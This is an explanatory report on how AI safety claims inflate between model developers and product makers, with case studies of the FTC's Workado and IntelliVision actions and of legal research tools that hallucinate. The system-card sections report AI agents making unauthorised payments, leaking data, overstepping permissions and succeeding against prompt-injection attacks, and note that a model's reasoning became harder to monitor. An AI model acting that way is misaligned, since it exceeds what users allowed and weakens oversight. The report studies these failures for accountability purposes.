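# How safety claims inflate as they pass from model developers to end products

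## What a safety assurance covers and how it changes along the chain

Claim inflation happens when a claim grows beyond the evidence behind it as successive businesses repeat it. It occurs in many trades, and the structure of the artificial intelligence industry makes it easy. A few companies train large AI models, and many more build those models into products such as writing aids, customer-service assistants and search tools, often with software from other suppliers in between. The people who test a model and the people who describe the finished product to a buyer therefore tend to work for different companies, and the description can differ greatly from what the tests showed.

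An assurance is a statement, backed by some evidence, that a thing has a stated property under stated conditions. Its scope is the object and version, the uses and users, and the period it covers. "Version 3 of our model refused 98% of the dangerous requests in an English-language test last March" has a fairly clear scope. The word "safe" alone has no scope, so a buyer who reads only that cannot tell what anyone tested.

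### Who can vouch for what

The chain begins with the model developer, the company or person that trains a model and releases it or sells access to it. A tool vendor supplies software that sits between the model and the product, such as an application framework, a gateway that routes requests, or a content filter. The product maker builds the model into a product and sells it to users. The buyer is last in the chain and may be a consumer or an organisation that makes promises to its own customers. One company can hold several of these positions, as OpenAI does by developing the GPT models and making ChatGPT.

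What each party can truthfully assure depends on what it can observe. Suppose a software firm sells garden centres an assistant that answers shoppers' questions about weedkillers and pesticides. The developer of the underlying model can report how a named version did on named tests and describe the safeguards on its own service, but it has never seen the garden assistant. The vendor of the content filter can report what share of a test set the filter caught and how many harmless messages it blocked by mistake. Only the software firm can observe the complete assistant, with its instructions and product database in place, so the firm has to check whether it gives the right dilution for a weedkiller. If the firm doesn't, very likely nobody will. The garden centre can vouch for its own conduct, for instance that a trained employee reads a sample of the conversations every week.

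### A current system card and the terms that go with it

Developers publish their assurances mainly in model cards, which state a model's intended uses, test results and limits. Longer ones are called system cards. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) is a recent and fairly candid example. In its opening summary, OpenAI reports that the model resists attacks better than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, and is better aligned, meaning roughly that it more reliably does what its developer and users intend. The same summary reports that Astra has reached OpenAI's "Critical" level of cybersecurity capability and that its reasoning has become harder to monitor. A product maker that quotes "better aligned" but omits the monitoring result is quoting accurately, but it gives its buyers a more favorable picture than OpenAI did.

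The body of the card contains further qualifications. OpenAI ran many of its safety tests on the model without the safeguards used in its products. It built many of the tests from cases that earlier models had handled badly, and it warns that the error rates do not represent ordinary traffic. The true rates are probably lower in OpenAI's own products, but they could be higher or lower in another company's product. In the tests for deception, OpenAI left out standard protective instructions that it includes in all its own products, and a business that buys access to the model alone presumably has to write its own. In another test, OpenAI planted two tempting targets around very difficult hacking exercises, and Astra attacked neither. OpenAI adds that this result does not establish how the model would treat other boundaries in real settings.

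The document also changes. OpenAI published the card on 3 September 2026 and replaced Astra's scores on a health benchmark on 22 September, because it had misconfigured the original run. Anyone who had copied the original scores onto a product page was then advertising figures that OpenAI had withdrawn. By 17 November OpenAI had published a card for the next version, GPT-6.2, whose results describe yet another system.

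OpenAI states the limits more bluntly in its contracts. Its *Service terms*, updated on 13 November 2026, tell users that "GPT" in the name of someone else's customised chatbot does not imply that OpenAI made, supports or endorses it, and that OpenAI does not develop or verify third-party apps. People who build such chatbots are solely responsible for what they upload and the resulting output, and must keep everything they publish about the chatbots complete, accurate and not misleading. OpenAI promises to protect businesses that buy access to its models against certain intellectual-property claims over output, but not if the customer ignored the safety features or the claim arises from using the output in combination with other companies' products. A 2025 version of OpenAI's services agreement also forbids business customers from letting their end users break the law or OpenAI's policies.

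The card reports that Astra scored 64.7 on HealthBench Professional, a benchmark of capability and safety in clinicians' work, the highest score of the models compared. OpenAI's service terms exclude diagnosing and treating illness from the intended uses of its services. A good test result doesn't contradict an excluded use, but the maker of a symptom checker has a commercial reason to repeat the score and none to repeat the exclusion.

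### Four ways a claim outgrows its evidence

The garden assistant can illustrate all four changes.

| What changes | What the evidence supports | What the buyer reads |
|---|---|---|
| Object: a part becomes the whole | "The model refused 98% of dangerous requests." | "Our assistant refuses 98% of dangerous requests." |
| Conditions: tested uses become all uses | "It gave the right dilution for the 40 weedkillers we tried." | "It gives the right advice on any garden chemical." |
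| Degree: fewer errors become none | "It makes half as many dosage errors as last year's version." | "It does not make dosage errors." |
| Kind: a process or legal status becomes safety | "An outside auditor reviewed our security procedures." | "Independently certified safe." |

A change of object happens easily when one company tests the model and another sells the product. Dropping a phrase is enough to change the conditions. Workado, for example, sold a detector suited to academic text as a detector of AI writing in general. A change of degree is the easiest to catch because the original number is usually still available somewhere. A change of kind is harder to spot because the reader has no two figures to compare. For example, a SOC 2 report gives an accountant's opinion on a service company's controls over security and related matters, but a customer can easily mistake it for an assessment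 of the product.

An inflated claim may turn out to be true. The garden assistant may refuse 98% of dangerous requests, as the seller says, but the claim is inflated because nobody has checked it.

An inflated claim starts from real evidence, whereas a fabricated claim never had any. Tracing a claim back to its origin shows which kind it is. If it came from a real test with a narrower scope, it has been inflated, and restoring that scope will repair it. This repair isn't possible when the test was invented or the claim has no source at all. A copywriter can inflate a claim in good faith, having seen only the previous company's summary, or deliberately, knowing which words to drop.

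Ren and colleagues, in *Safetywashing* (2024), use "safetywashing" to mean presenting gains in capability as gains in safety. They compared results on AI safety benchmarks with measures of general capability across dozens of models, and found that scores on many of the safety benchmarks correlated closely with capability and with the amount of computation used in training. A better score on such a benchmark may reflect little more than a bigger or more capable model. The score can be accurate, but people can misunderstand what it measures. A developer can safetywash alone, whereas claim inflation, as defined here, requires a series of businesses. The two easily combine when a product maker inherits a safetywashed score and attaches it to the product.

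### Why a model's result does not carry over to a product

A model passing a safety test does not show that a product containing it would pass, because a language model's behaviour depends on everything that reaches it, and the product maker changes most of that. The maker writes new instructions, which the model receives before each conversation. It may also fine-tune the model, which means training it further on the maker's own examples. This alters the model's internal numbers, so the model in the product is no longer exactly the one the developer tested. The maker also connects tools, so a bad answer can lead to a wrong payment, and strangers' emails and web pages can reach the model with hostile instructions hidden in them, an attack known as prompt injection. The product's customers ask different things from the people in the test, and may continue for an hour where the test stopped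 after one question.

*Upstream and Downstream AI Safety* (McDermid, Jia and Habli, 2025) points out that traditional safety engineering assesses a system in its context of use, which for a self-driving car includes the road layout, speed limits and weather. Safety work on the most advanced AI models, by contrast, typically addresses questions that aren't tied to a particular application, such as whether a model will explain how to make a bomb.

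Measurements from 2026 show that a product's instructions can make a large difference to one model's safety and little to another's. For the Astra card, OpenAI tested its models in simulated offices with email, messaging and sales software, and counted unintended outcomes such as leaked data or unauthorised payments. It ran each model with and without a confirmation policy, a set of instructions on when to stop and ask the user. With the policy, GPT-5.6 Sol's rate of unintended outcomes fell from 18.8% to 8.0%, and its rate of unauthorised transactions fell from 38.0% to 7.4%. The policy made much less difference for Astra, whose overall rate fell from 3.4% to 3.0% while its rate of data leaks rose from 4.3% to 4.5%. A product maker therefore cannot assume that an effect measured on one model will hold after an upgrade.

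The outside evaluator SecureBio found a starker difference between configurations of one model. Its *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) describes tests using requests for help in evading the screening that DNA-synthesis companies use to catch dangerous orders. An early variant, with OpenAI's separate biological filters switched off, refused 2.1% of the requests, while every variant with the full production safeguards refused all of them. Someone who asked whether GPT-6.2 Astra refuses such requests could thus have received two honest and nearly opposite answers. Results also changed between versions, since earlier pre-release models had refused every such request even without the filters. After SecureBio reported the problem, OpenAI supplied a corrected variant that refused every request with the filters still off.

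Some results do carry over. On 29 September OpenAI added an appendix to the Astra card for "dots", a new product in which the same model works as an always-on agent with its own computer and browser. OpenAI reran many of the card's tests for the appendix. Rates of severe misbehaviour were similarly low in dots and in Codex, OpenAI's coding product. In a test with a message board full of improper instructions, the model had engaged with the board in 27% of the original runs but did so in none of the runs inside dots, where the product's own policy discourages such contact. The repeated tests show that a product can be safer than the model card would suggest.

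Developers sometimes make the inference without a second test. In its June 2026 announcement of Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, Anthropic gives the result of an alignment assessment of Mythos and adds that Fable's level will be similar because both are the same underlying model. Anthropic states the inference and the reason for it openly, and the inference is plausible for a general tendency such as deceptiveness. It would be much weaker for the refusal of biological requests, because the safeguards around a model can determine whether a request is refused. According to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the 5.1 versions of both, such safeguards are what distinguish Fable from Mythos.

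### Is safety a property of a model at all?

Narayanan and Kapoor (2024) argue in *AI safety is not a model property* that, with a few exceptions, questions about a model's safety are meaningless until a context is specified. Their main example is phishing. A phishing email may tell its recipient that a deadline is near and ask them to open an attachment. The text is ordinary office prose, and the harm is in the attachment, which the model never receives. To guarantee that a model never helps with phishing, a developer would have to make it refuse to write emails. Disinformation presents the same problem, since a propagandist can ask for accurate summaries of real news and add the misleading frame afterwards. In both cases, the person misusing the model withholds the fact that would show the request is harmful, so defences outside the model, such as email scanners, work better.

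They limit the thesis mainly to misuse and think it holds less strongly for accidents, bias or prompt injection. They also accept that some outputs, such as sexual images of children, are harmful in any context, so training a model to refuse them makes sense. In their view, people believe in safe models because the belief is convenient. If safety belonged to the model, a company could establish it once, before release, and questions of liability would have fairly clear answers.

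Cullen (2024), replying in *AI Safety is Sometimes a Model Property*, grants many of Narayanan and Kapoor's points but objects to the blanket claim that safety is not a model property. Cullen argues that some safety measures belong in the model and others in the system or the place of use, and that choosing between them takes case-by-case judgement. SecureBio's findings support this view. Attackers can get around separate filters, and developers switch them off for some trusted customers, leaving only the model's own refusals. The office tests support it too, since Astra went wrong about a fifth as often as Sol under identical conditions without the confirmation policy. Some of what makes a system safe is therefore in the model, where developers can measure and improve it. Part of Narayanan and Kapoor's essay is also out of date. They played down biological risk on the ground that the information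 was already on the internet and the hard part was the laboratory work, but GPT-6.2 Astra now scores about 61% on a test of practical virology where the expert baseline is 21.6%.

These objections show that work on the model makes products safer, but not that a result for the model also holds for the product. Claim inflation depends only on that second inference. A reader can agree with Cullen about where to put the safeguards and still think that a product maker needs evidence about its own product.

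### From one reply to fifty

A claim that a chatbot is "99% safe" may be true of each reply but overstate the safety of a whole conversation. Suppose 1% of the chatbot's replies are harmful and each reply is independent of the others. The chance that fifty replies in a row are all harmless is 0.99⁵⁰, or about 60.5%. A user who has a fifty-reply conversation therefore has about a 39.5% chance of receiving at least one harmful reply.

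Real failures are rarely independent, so a user's chance of meeting one depends on how they cluster. With a failure rate of 1% per reply and conversations of fifty replies, that chance is only 1% if one conversation in a hundred fails in every reply and the rest never fail. If failures never occur twice in the same conversation, the chance rises to 50%, the highest that a 1% rate allows. A middle case is probably more realistic. If a tenth of users ask about a subject on which the chatbot fails 10% of the time, and it never fails the other users, the average is still 1% per reply. About 10% of all users will then meet a failure within fifty replies, but among the affected tenth the figure is 99.5%. An average that looks tolerable can therefore hide a group for whom the product hardly works. Whether or not failures are independent, the expected total for a thousand users with fifty replies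 each is 500 harmful replies.

Developers have begun to publish figures for repeated exposure. For the Astra card, the testing company Gray Swan tried 1,810 prompt-injection attacks and estimated that an attacker with fifteen attempts at a scenario would succeed 8.5% of the time, compared with 27.0% for GPT-5.6 Sol. In OpenAI's own test of a similar danger, robustness was 99.79% per query. The two tests used different attacks, so the 8.5% and 99.79% figures can't be converted into each other, but a sales page would probably print the 99.79%.

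In the dots appendix, OpenAI also varied the length of the work by giving the agent five or ten related tasks between a first task and a last one. The agent overstepped its permissions in moderately serious ways in 8.6% of runs with five tasks in between and 19.7% of runs with ten. If every task carried the same independent risk, the rate for the longer runs would have been between 14% and 17%. The excess may be chance, or the risk per task may grow as the work goes on. If it does grow, scaling up a short test's result by the number of tasks would still underestimate the danger of a long session.

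### How the caveats get lost

A company that describes its product as "safe in English, on single questions, in March" is at a disadvantage against a competitor that describes its product as "safe". It can remove the qualifying phrase without adding any false statement. Sellers face this pressure at every sale along the chain, and once one company deletes a caveat, the next company doesn't receive it and so can't restore it.

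Knowledge of an AI system's risks is also divided among the companies in the chain. *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI*, a 2026 paper on accountability, gives three reasons why the business that finally uses a system may not know its risks. Suppliers may withhold what they know, most likely for commercial confidentiality. A supplier may be unaware that it has created a risk. Or the risk may arise only when technologies from different suppliers interact, and appear once the system is in use. Better documentation would help with the first problem but can do little about the third, because there is no caveat to pass on before the technologies are combined.

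Caveats may also get lost because nobody considers it their job to pass them on. Widder and Nafus interviewed engineers for a 2023 study, which *Mapping the AI Supply Chain* (2026) summarises. The engineers described AI systems as modular, assembled from components and services, and people took responsibility only for the components they directly controlled, which can leave harms elsewhere unaddressed. If the same applies to caveats, the developer would consider its job done once the limit is in the card, while the product maker would see the model's limits as the developer's responsibility. Interviews can explain such neglect but can't show how common it is. *Recourse, Repair, Reparation, & Prevention* (2025) describes the result as a "nobody's fault" environment, in which each participant can plausibly blame another and the lack of shared records makes it hard to find where things went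 wrong.

### The evidence an advertiser must hold

American advertising law requires the business that makes a claim to hold evidence for it at the time, known as substantiation. According to the Federal Trade Commission's guide to advertising, a company needs a "reasonable basis", meaning objective evidence, before an advertisement runs. The guide lists safety among the claims that matter to a buyer's decision. The kind of evidence depends on the claim. Under the Commission's policy statement on substantiation, a firm that writes "tests prove" must have at least the level of proof it advertises, and a firm whose advertisement only implies a certain type of support must have that support too. A product maker that writes "tests prove our assistant is safe" based on a system card therefore has a problem even if every figure in the card is correct, because the tests in the card were not run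 on that assistant.

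## Workado: a student model for academic text sold as a general AI detector

Workado, an Arizona company formerly called Content at Scale AI, sold the AI Content Detector, a tool that estimates whether a person or a language model wrote a passage. It advertised the tool as 98.3% accurate, but its evidence concerned a different kind of text from the one its customers wrote. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) alleges in its *Complaint*, issued in August 2025, that Workado took the figure from tests that students in Norway had run on academic writing. Workado settled without admitting or denying the allegations, so no court has ruled on them, but much of the underlying material is public and supports the FTC's account.

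### From a bachelor's thesis to a subscription

Nicolai Thorer Sivesind and Andreas Bentzen Winje built the model for a bachelor's thesis at the Norwegian University of Science and Technology. They fine-tuned RoBERTa, an existing open language model, on 20,000 research abstracts, half written by people and half by ChatGPT. They named it RoBERTa-academic-detector and released it for anyone to download. It was one of twelve detectors they describe in their project card on Hugging Face, a website where developers share models. They trained each on Wikipedia introductions, abstracts or both. According to the FTC, they tested the academic detector on academic text, non-academic text and a mixture of the two, using material they had not trained it on, and posted the results online.

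The FTC alleges that Workado did not build, train or fine-tune the model. Workado offered it through a web page where customers pasted in their writing and got it back with each sentence marked red, orange or green. Limited use was free, and from September 2023 to August 2024 Workado also sold unlimited use for $49 a month. It aimed the detector mainly at advertisers, marketers, students and other writers. Some wanted to know whether their AI-drafted copy would pass as human. For others, a wrong answer could have serious consequences, and the FTC gives the examples of a student falsely accused of cheating and a journalist whose article an editor rejects.

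On its website in October 2023, Workado said that the detector could tell human from AI writing with 98.3% accuracy, and named ChatGPT, GPT-4, Claude and Bard among the sources it could recognise. It also said that the detector had been trained on blog posts, essays and Wikipedia entries. The advertising that the FTC quotes does not name the students' model. Workado also presented a type of error as a selling point, writing that the detector "will even flag human-written text as AI if it sounds robotic". A customer whose own paragraph was flagged could assume that the writing sounded robotic and not suspect an error.

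### What the tests measured

Accuracy is the share of all texts, human and AI-written, that a detector classifies correctly. The detection rate, also called recall, is the share of AI-written texts that it identifies. A detector can have a respectable accuracy and a poor detection rate, because accuracy also counts correctly classified human texts. *Artificial Writing and Automated Detection* (2025), a summary of an audit of four detectors, therefore counts false positives, where the detector flags a human text as AI, separately from false negatives, where it misses an AI text. A single accuracy figure does not show which error is more common.

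The students' best accuracy on a mix of human and AI non-academic text was 74.5%, according to the FTC, and the model detected only 53.2% of the AI-written texts. The FTC does not give the share of human texts that the model classified correctly, but the two published figures allow an estimate. Suppose both come from one test with equal numbers of human and AI texts. Accuracy is then the average of the two success rates:

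(53.2% + *h*) / 2 = 74.5%, so *h* = 95.8%

On that assumption the model classified about 95.8% of the human texts correctly and wrongly flagged the other 4.2%.

The assumption is plausible because the students trained the model on an even split and their results on abstracts also fit one, but it may be wrong. The FTC calls 74.5% the "best result", so the 53.2% could come from a different run. The estimate also depends on the mix of texts. If AI had written only 40% of them, the same two figures would imply a success rate of 88.7% on human text.

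The table compares this estimate with the results for abstracts on the project card, where the students report an accuracy of 98.2% for this detector, 0.1 percentage points below Workado's figure. The last column is calculated assuming an even split.

| Kind of text | Accuracy | AI texts detected | Human texts classified correctly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Research abstracts | 98.2% | 99.7% | about 96.7% |
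| Non-academic text | 74.5% at best | 53.2% | about 95.8% |

If the estimate is right, the model classified human writing about as accurately outside academia as inside it, and nearly all the loss of accuracy came from AI text that it failed to detect. Presumably it had learned to recognise ChatGPT abstracts, and other AI text often looked different.

The detector's accuracy for a customer depended on what the customer submitted. Given a thousand non-academic texts, half of them AI-written, it would catch 266 of the AI texts, miss 234 and wrongly flag 21 human ones. About 93% of its flags would be correct, but about a third of the texts it passed as human would be AI-written. A marketer who submitted only AI-drafted copy, to check whether it passed as human, would get a correct answer 53.2% of the time. The FTC is referring to this kind of customer when it compares the detector to a coin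 toss.

If an editor received 1,000 articles, 100 of them AI-written, the detector would flag about 53 of the AI articles and 38 of the human ones. Roughly four in ten of the writers it flagged would not have used AI. Yet its accuracy would rise to 91.5%, because more of the texts would be human-written and it classifies most of those correctly. A detector that labelled every article human would score 90%. An accuracy figure should therefore be reported with the proportions of human and AI texts tested, as well as the kind of text.

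### How the FTC's own summary changed the measure

In its press release of 28 April 2025, the FTC announced that independent testing had shown an "accuracy rate on general-purpose content" of just 53%, citing its complaint. In the complaint, 53% is the detection rate for AI-written text, and the same paragraph gives the accuracy on non-academic content as 74.5%. Reporting the detection rate as accuracy made the detector look worse than the evidence showed. If the detector had been right only 53% of the time on an even mix of human and AI text, it would have flagged nearly half of the human texts as machine-written, whereas the students' figures suggest about one in twenty-four.

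The word "independent" also needs care. The testers were independent of Workado, but they were the students who had made the model.

Other organisations passed the new version on. The law firm Crowell & Moring repeated the 53% "accuracy rate" to its clients in *FTC Cracks Down on AI Model's AI Detection Claims* (2025), and the legal news service Law360 also repeated it in *FTC Requires Co. To Cease Inaccurate AI Detection Claims* (2025). The Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC, 2025), a research and advocacy group, shortened it further, writing that the service "was only 53% accurate" without mentioning the kind of text. CyberScoop's *Workado settles with FTC over allegations it inflated its AI detectors' capabilities* used the complaint and kept the figure as the share of AI text detected. The FTC's *Analysis of Proposed Consent Order To Aid Public Comment* (2025), issued four days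 after the press release, was more careful and applied the 53% to "non-academic AI-generated text".

The error doesn't vindicate Workado, because 74.5% is also far below 98.3%. Nobody in this second chain was selling a detector, yet the figure still lost its scope within weeks. Haste and the wish for a short sentence can evidently have some of the same effect as commercial pressure.

### What inflated the claim

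A change of conditions, one of the four changes by which a claim can outgrow its evidence, was the main problem here. The students had measured 98% on research abstracts by people and ChatGPT. Workado applied the figure to marketing copy and other plain prose, and to text from GPT-4, Claude and Bard, though the students had used none of these models to generate training material. According to the FTC, Workado ran no tests of its own to see whether the result held under these conditions.

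The claim also shifted from the model to the product. Workado left the model unaltered, but its product marked individual sentences. The students' figure was for research abstracts, and a success rate on abstracts is weak evidence about single sentences. The FTC does not pursue this point, and the complaint does not explain how Workado turned the model's output into colours.

The degree and kind of claim stayed the same. Workado still described the result as accuracy and sometimes rounded it down to 98%. A suspicious buyer who found the students' results for abstracts would have seen almost the same number and might have been reassured.

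The claim about blogs and Wikipedia is closer to fabrication, since the students trained this model only on abstracts. It may still have been an innocent mistake. Workado had offered a detector since at least November 2022, but the edit history of *roberta-academic-detector* (2023), posted under the user name andreas122001, begins on 7 May 2023. Unless Workado obtained the model privately, its detector must have used something else at first, and the description could be left over from that version. Someone may also have confused the academic detector with related detectors, some of which were trained on Wikipedia. The FTC offers no explanation, and neither guess would explain why Workado left the description online until June 2024.

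### What the order requires

The FTC's final *Decision and Order*, issued on 21 August 2025, allows Workado to make claims about how well its products detect AI content only if the claims are not misleading and Workado has competent and reliable evidence for them. Workado must have that evidence when it first makes a claim and every time it repeats it. The evidence must also be sufficient in "timeliness", so a test on the output of old language models will presumably stop being sufficient as new ones appear. This wording is less strict than CyberScoop's interpretation, which was that Workado must repeat its tests each time it makes a claim.

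The record-keeping rules address what went wrong more directly. For any evidence it relies on, Workado must keep the test data, any documents comparing how the test and training data were processed, and any documents explaining why the test data suit the uses it expects. It must also keep the statistical analysis, including any confusion matrices, which are tables showing how many texts of each class a detector got right and wrong. A confusion matrix for non-academic text would have shown the 53.2% and the 74.5% together and made them hard to mix up.

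Workado also had to email its subscribers a notice about the settlement that the FTC drafted, but it does not have to notify people who used only the free version. It must file compliance reports for several years, and the order lasts twenty years. The order imposes no fine, though a later violation could cost Workado up to $53,088.

Two groups asked the FTC to require more of Workado than the order did. EPIC argued in its comment, *Workado, LLC., FTC File No. 232-3092* (2025), that ordinary consumers cannot test an AI company's claims and that Workado should have to submit its algorithms to outside testers. The Center for AI and Digital Policy made a similar request and also wanted Workado to publish its tools' efficacy on its website. The FTC declined both proposals, replying that the order already dealt adequately with the conduct.

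The FTC's May analysis describes a duty for Workado to post a statement of the supporting evidence online within a day of making a claim. Neither the proposed *Decision and Order* (2025) nor the final one contains that duty, although both still refer to a provision titled "Public Statement Regarding Competent and Reliable Evidence". Most likely someone removed the provision from an earlier draft and overlooked the cross-reference. The FTC can inspect the evidence for Workado's future claims, but without that provision the order gives buyers no right to see it.

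### Did the students' documentation fail?

The students disclosed the model's main limit in its name. On their Hugging Face project card, they also stated that they had trained the academic detectors on research abstracts, and they labeled the scores "in-domain", meaning the test texts were of the same kind as the training texts. The card's results also show that performance depended on the type of text. A detector trained on both Wikipedia and abstracts scored 99.7% on Wikipedia text but 82.9% on abstracts, on a measure that combines the detection rate with the share of flags that are correct.

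Still, the card has no section on intended uses or limits. It gives no results for the academic detectors outside academic text, only links to the thesis and to a site with further metrics. A copywriter might not understand "in-domain", though a programmer probably would.

Better documentation probably wouldn't have prevented the mistake, but it would have made it harder to excuse. The model's name alone should have prompted someone at Workado to ask whether it worked on marketing copy. A small test would have answered the question, because at the detection rate the students found, the detector would have missed about 47 of every 100 AI-written marketing texts, compared with about two at the advertised 98.3%. The FTC does not establish who at Workado read the results or whether the people writing the advertisements saw them, so the omission could have been careless or deliberate.

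The quality of the model card made little difference to Workado's customers. The audit summary *Artificial Writing and Automated Detection* attributes the difficulty of checking detectors' accuracy claims to proprietary data and methods. Here the test results were public, but customers who did not know which model the product used had no reason to look for them. Product makers can learn from a model card if they choose to read it, but the card cannot make them run a test or repeat a caveat. Students who give a model away are unlikely to notice what a distant company writes about it.

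The FTC built its case on the students' published figures and did not report any tests of its own. Workado's accuracy claims ran until about 21 June 2024. The order gave it until February 2026, about 20 months later, to tell existing subscribers that the FTC had found no proof for the claims.

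## Low error rates advertised as zero: face recognition, legal research and hospital notes

Workado barely changed the students' figure but applied it to the wrong kind of text. Other sellers have changed the figure, advertising an error rate that was low, or that they only hoped would be low, as zero or nearly zero. IntelliVision did this with face recognition for home security, and legal publishers did it with research tools. Texas accused Pieces Technologies of something similar over software that summarises hospital records.

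### IntelliVision and "zero" bias

IntelliVision sells face recognition software to equipment manufacturers and system integrators. Its parent company, Nice North America, sells two consumer products that contain the software, a home security system and a smart home touch panel. Residents register their faces and then scan them to gain access. According to the FTC's complaint *In the Matter of IntelliVision Technologies Corp.*, announced in December 2024, IntelliVision advertised "zero gender or racial bias through model training with millions of faces" on its website. It also told trade customers considering the software for their own products that its accuracy was among the highest on the market.

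IntelliVision based its advertised claim of no bias on how it had trained the software. Training on a wide range of faces may well narrow the gaps between groups, but only a test of the finished software can show whether any gap remains. The FTC alleges that IntelliVision had no test that supported its claim. In 2019, 2022 and 2023 IntelliVision submitted algorithms to the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which tests face recognition from many developers and publishes the results. The FTC concluded from these results that the algorithms' error rates differed between groups, including by sex and region of birth, but it gives no figures for the gaps.

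The NIST results also undercut the claim to exceptional accuracy. The FTC says IntelliVision ranked outside the top 100 algorithms in December 2023 on the false non-match rate, which measures how often software fails to recognise the right person. But Biometric Update's *IntelliVision censured for misleading biometric accuracy and bias claims by FTC* reports ranks of 74th and 95th in two other categories, for an IntelliVision algorithm that searches for one face among many. Ferguson (2024), in *Concurring Statement of Commissioner Andrew N. Ferguson*, wrote that the software was not among the hundred best that NIST had tested, without specifying the measure.

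IntelliVision's website said its software was trained on "millions of faces", but the FTC alleges that the company used images of about 100,000 people and created variants of them with technology. Variants can teach software to cope with different lighting, for example, but they don't add new people. Elsewhere on its website, IntelliVision wrote "millions of images". That may have been accurate, since an average of twenty images per person would make two million, and the FTC's charge concerns only the claim about faces.

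IntelliVision also advertised anti-spoofing technology and promised that nobody could trick the system by holding up a photo or playing a video. The FTC considers the company's testing insufficient for such an unqualified claim, and no finite number of tests could prove it. If a photo fools the system in 1% of attempts, the chance that 300 independent attempts all fail is 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 5%. A tester who sees 300 failed attempts in a row can therefore be reasonably confident only that the success rate is below about 1%.

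### Equal on one error and unequal on another

All five FTC commissioners voted for the complaint, but Ferguson wrote separately to avoid implying that unbiased software must have equal error rates for every race and sex. Bias might instead be defined by the developers' intentions, or by how carefully they tried to avoid artificial disparities. Ferguson did not choose among these definitions, but argued that IntelliVision needed to state which one it meant, if it had one in mind. Since it didn't, it had to have evidence for every reasonable interpretation, and a reasonable customer could take "zero bias" to mean equal rates of both false positives and false negatives.

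A false match occurs when the software accepts a stranger as the resident, and a false non-match occurs when it rejects the resident. The rates of these two errors can differ. Suppose a manufacturer tests a door panel on two groups of people.

| Invented test | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Attempts by strangers | 10,000 | 10,000 |
| Strangers accepted (false matches) | 10, or 0.1% | 10, or 0.1% |
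| Attempts by residents | 10,000 | 10,000 |
| Residents rejected (false non-matches) | 100, or 1% | 400, or 4% |

This can happen because the software gives each pair of images a similarity score and accepts pairs that score above a threshold. Strangers' scores may be spread the same way in both groups, which makes the false-match rates equal. If residents' scores tend to be lower in group B, perhaps because the camera captures darker skin poorly in a dim hallway, the software will reject more of those residents. Lowering the threshold would admit more of them, but also more strangers.

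A seller who looked only at false matches could truthfully report no difference between the groups. But a resident who uses the panel four times a day would face about 15 rejections a year in group A and 58 in group B. The overall accuracy of 98.7% would not show this gap. Patrick Grother of NIST, in Biometric Update's *NIST report tackles issue of bias in facial biometrics*, notes that a false negative may be only an inconvenience that a second attempt fixes. A false match on a door panel lets a stranger in, so a buyer needs to know both error rates.

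Results also depend on which type of error is measured. ITIF's *The Critics Were Wrong* (2020), a think tank's analysis of NIST data, reports that some highly accurate algorithms had undetectably small gaps in false positives between groups, and that most algorithms had lower false-negative rates for black men than for white men. How large a gap looks also depends on how it is presented. In one NIST example, from the Security Industry Association's *What NIST Data Shows About Facial Recognition and Demographics*, the false match rate was 0.1% for black women, ten times the rate for white men. Although it would be inaccurate to call that rate zero, a critic could accurately describe it as "ten times as high" and a seller as "one in a thousand".

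The FTC's order, made final in January 2025, bars IntelliVision from making claims about accuracy or lack of bias without competent and reliable testing. According to Faegre Drinker's *FTC Sends a Reminder to Facial Recognition Tech Companies* (2025), the order lasts 20 years and requires records of the number of images in a test and the number of different people in them. Those records should make it harder to present variants of the same image as new faces. The FTC quotes no advertising by Nice or other product makers, so it is unclear whether the claim appeared outside IntelliVision's website and presentations.

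### Legal research with real documents

The legal publishers' advertising relied on an equally ambiguous word, "hallucination". Language models sometimes write fluent but false statements, including citations of court cases that never took place. *How to Check AI's Legal Work Against Real Court Records* (Hicks, 2026) describes the best-known example, in which a Manhattan judge sanctioned two lawyers in 2023 for filing a brief full of cases that ChatGPT had made up.

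Legal publishers marketed AI tools to lawyers as a safer alternative. *Hallucination-Free?* (Magesh, Surani and colleagues, 2024) collected their claims. LexisNexis advertised "100% hallucination-free linked legal citations" for Lexis+ AI. Casetext said its assistant CoCounsel "does not make up facts". Thomson Reuters, which owns the legal database Westlaw, said it avoided hallucinations by relying on Westlaw's content, and its executive Mike Dahn told an interviewer that this reduced them "to nearly zero".

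The technique is retrieval-augmented generation. The tool searches a legal database for passages relevant to the user's question, and a language model uses them to write an answer. If the user asks when a court decided an obscure case, the model can take the date from the retrieved record, whereas it might otherwise guess a plausible year from the little it learned about the case in training.

Errors can still occur at both steps. The search may find the wrong documents, because passages about different law can use similar words. When Magesh and colleagues asked about the "moral wrong doctrine", Lexis+ AI relied on a source about moral turpitude, which is unrelated. The search can also return a real case that a higher court has since overruled. The model may also misread the right document. Westlaw's tool presented a defendant's announcement as the court's own position, and in other answers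 it gave the opposite of what the court had held.

A real citation may be of little use. When asked for notable opinions by Judge Luther A. Wilgarten, who is fictional, Lexis+ AI cited a real case by a different judge, probably because one of the parties was called Luther. The citation was still "hallucination-free" in LexisNexis's sense because it led to a real document.

### What the 2024 study found

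Magesh and colleagues assembled 202 questions and registered them publicly before testing, so that they could not pick the ones the tools got wrong. Eighty were general research questions, seventy depended on the jurisdiction or date, thirty asked for simple facts, and twenty-two contained a false premise. They graded the answers by hand. They counted an answer as hallucinated if it contained a false statement or cited a source that did not support it, and as incomplete if the tool refused to answer or gave a correct answer without citations. To check the grading, another person regraded 48 answers without seeing the first labels and agreed on 85.4%.

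The last column of the table is calculated from the others by leaving out the incomplete answers.

| Tool | Accurate | Incomplete | Hallucinated, share of questions | Hallucinated, share of complete answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lexis+ AI | 65% | 18% | 17% | about 21% |
| Westlaw AI-Assisted Research | 42% | 25% | 33% | about 44% |
| Ask Practical Law AI | 20% | 62% | about 17% | about 45% |

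All three tools hallucinated on a smaller share of questions than GPT-4 did without retrieval, so the publishers had a real improvement to advertise. The results look worse when only complete answers are counted. Ask Practical Law AI, a second Thomson Reuters product, matched Lexis+ AI's hallucination rate across all questions, largely because it so often failed to give a complete answer. Its complete answers were more than twice as likely as those from Lexis+ AI to contain hallucinations. Magesh and colleagues found that the complete answers from both Thomson Reuters tools were not significantly more trustworthy than GPT-4's.

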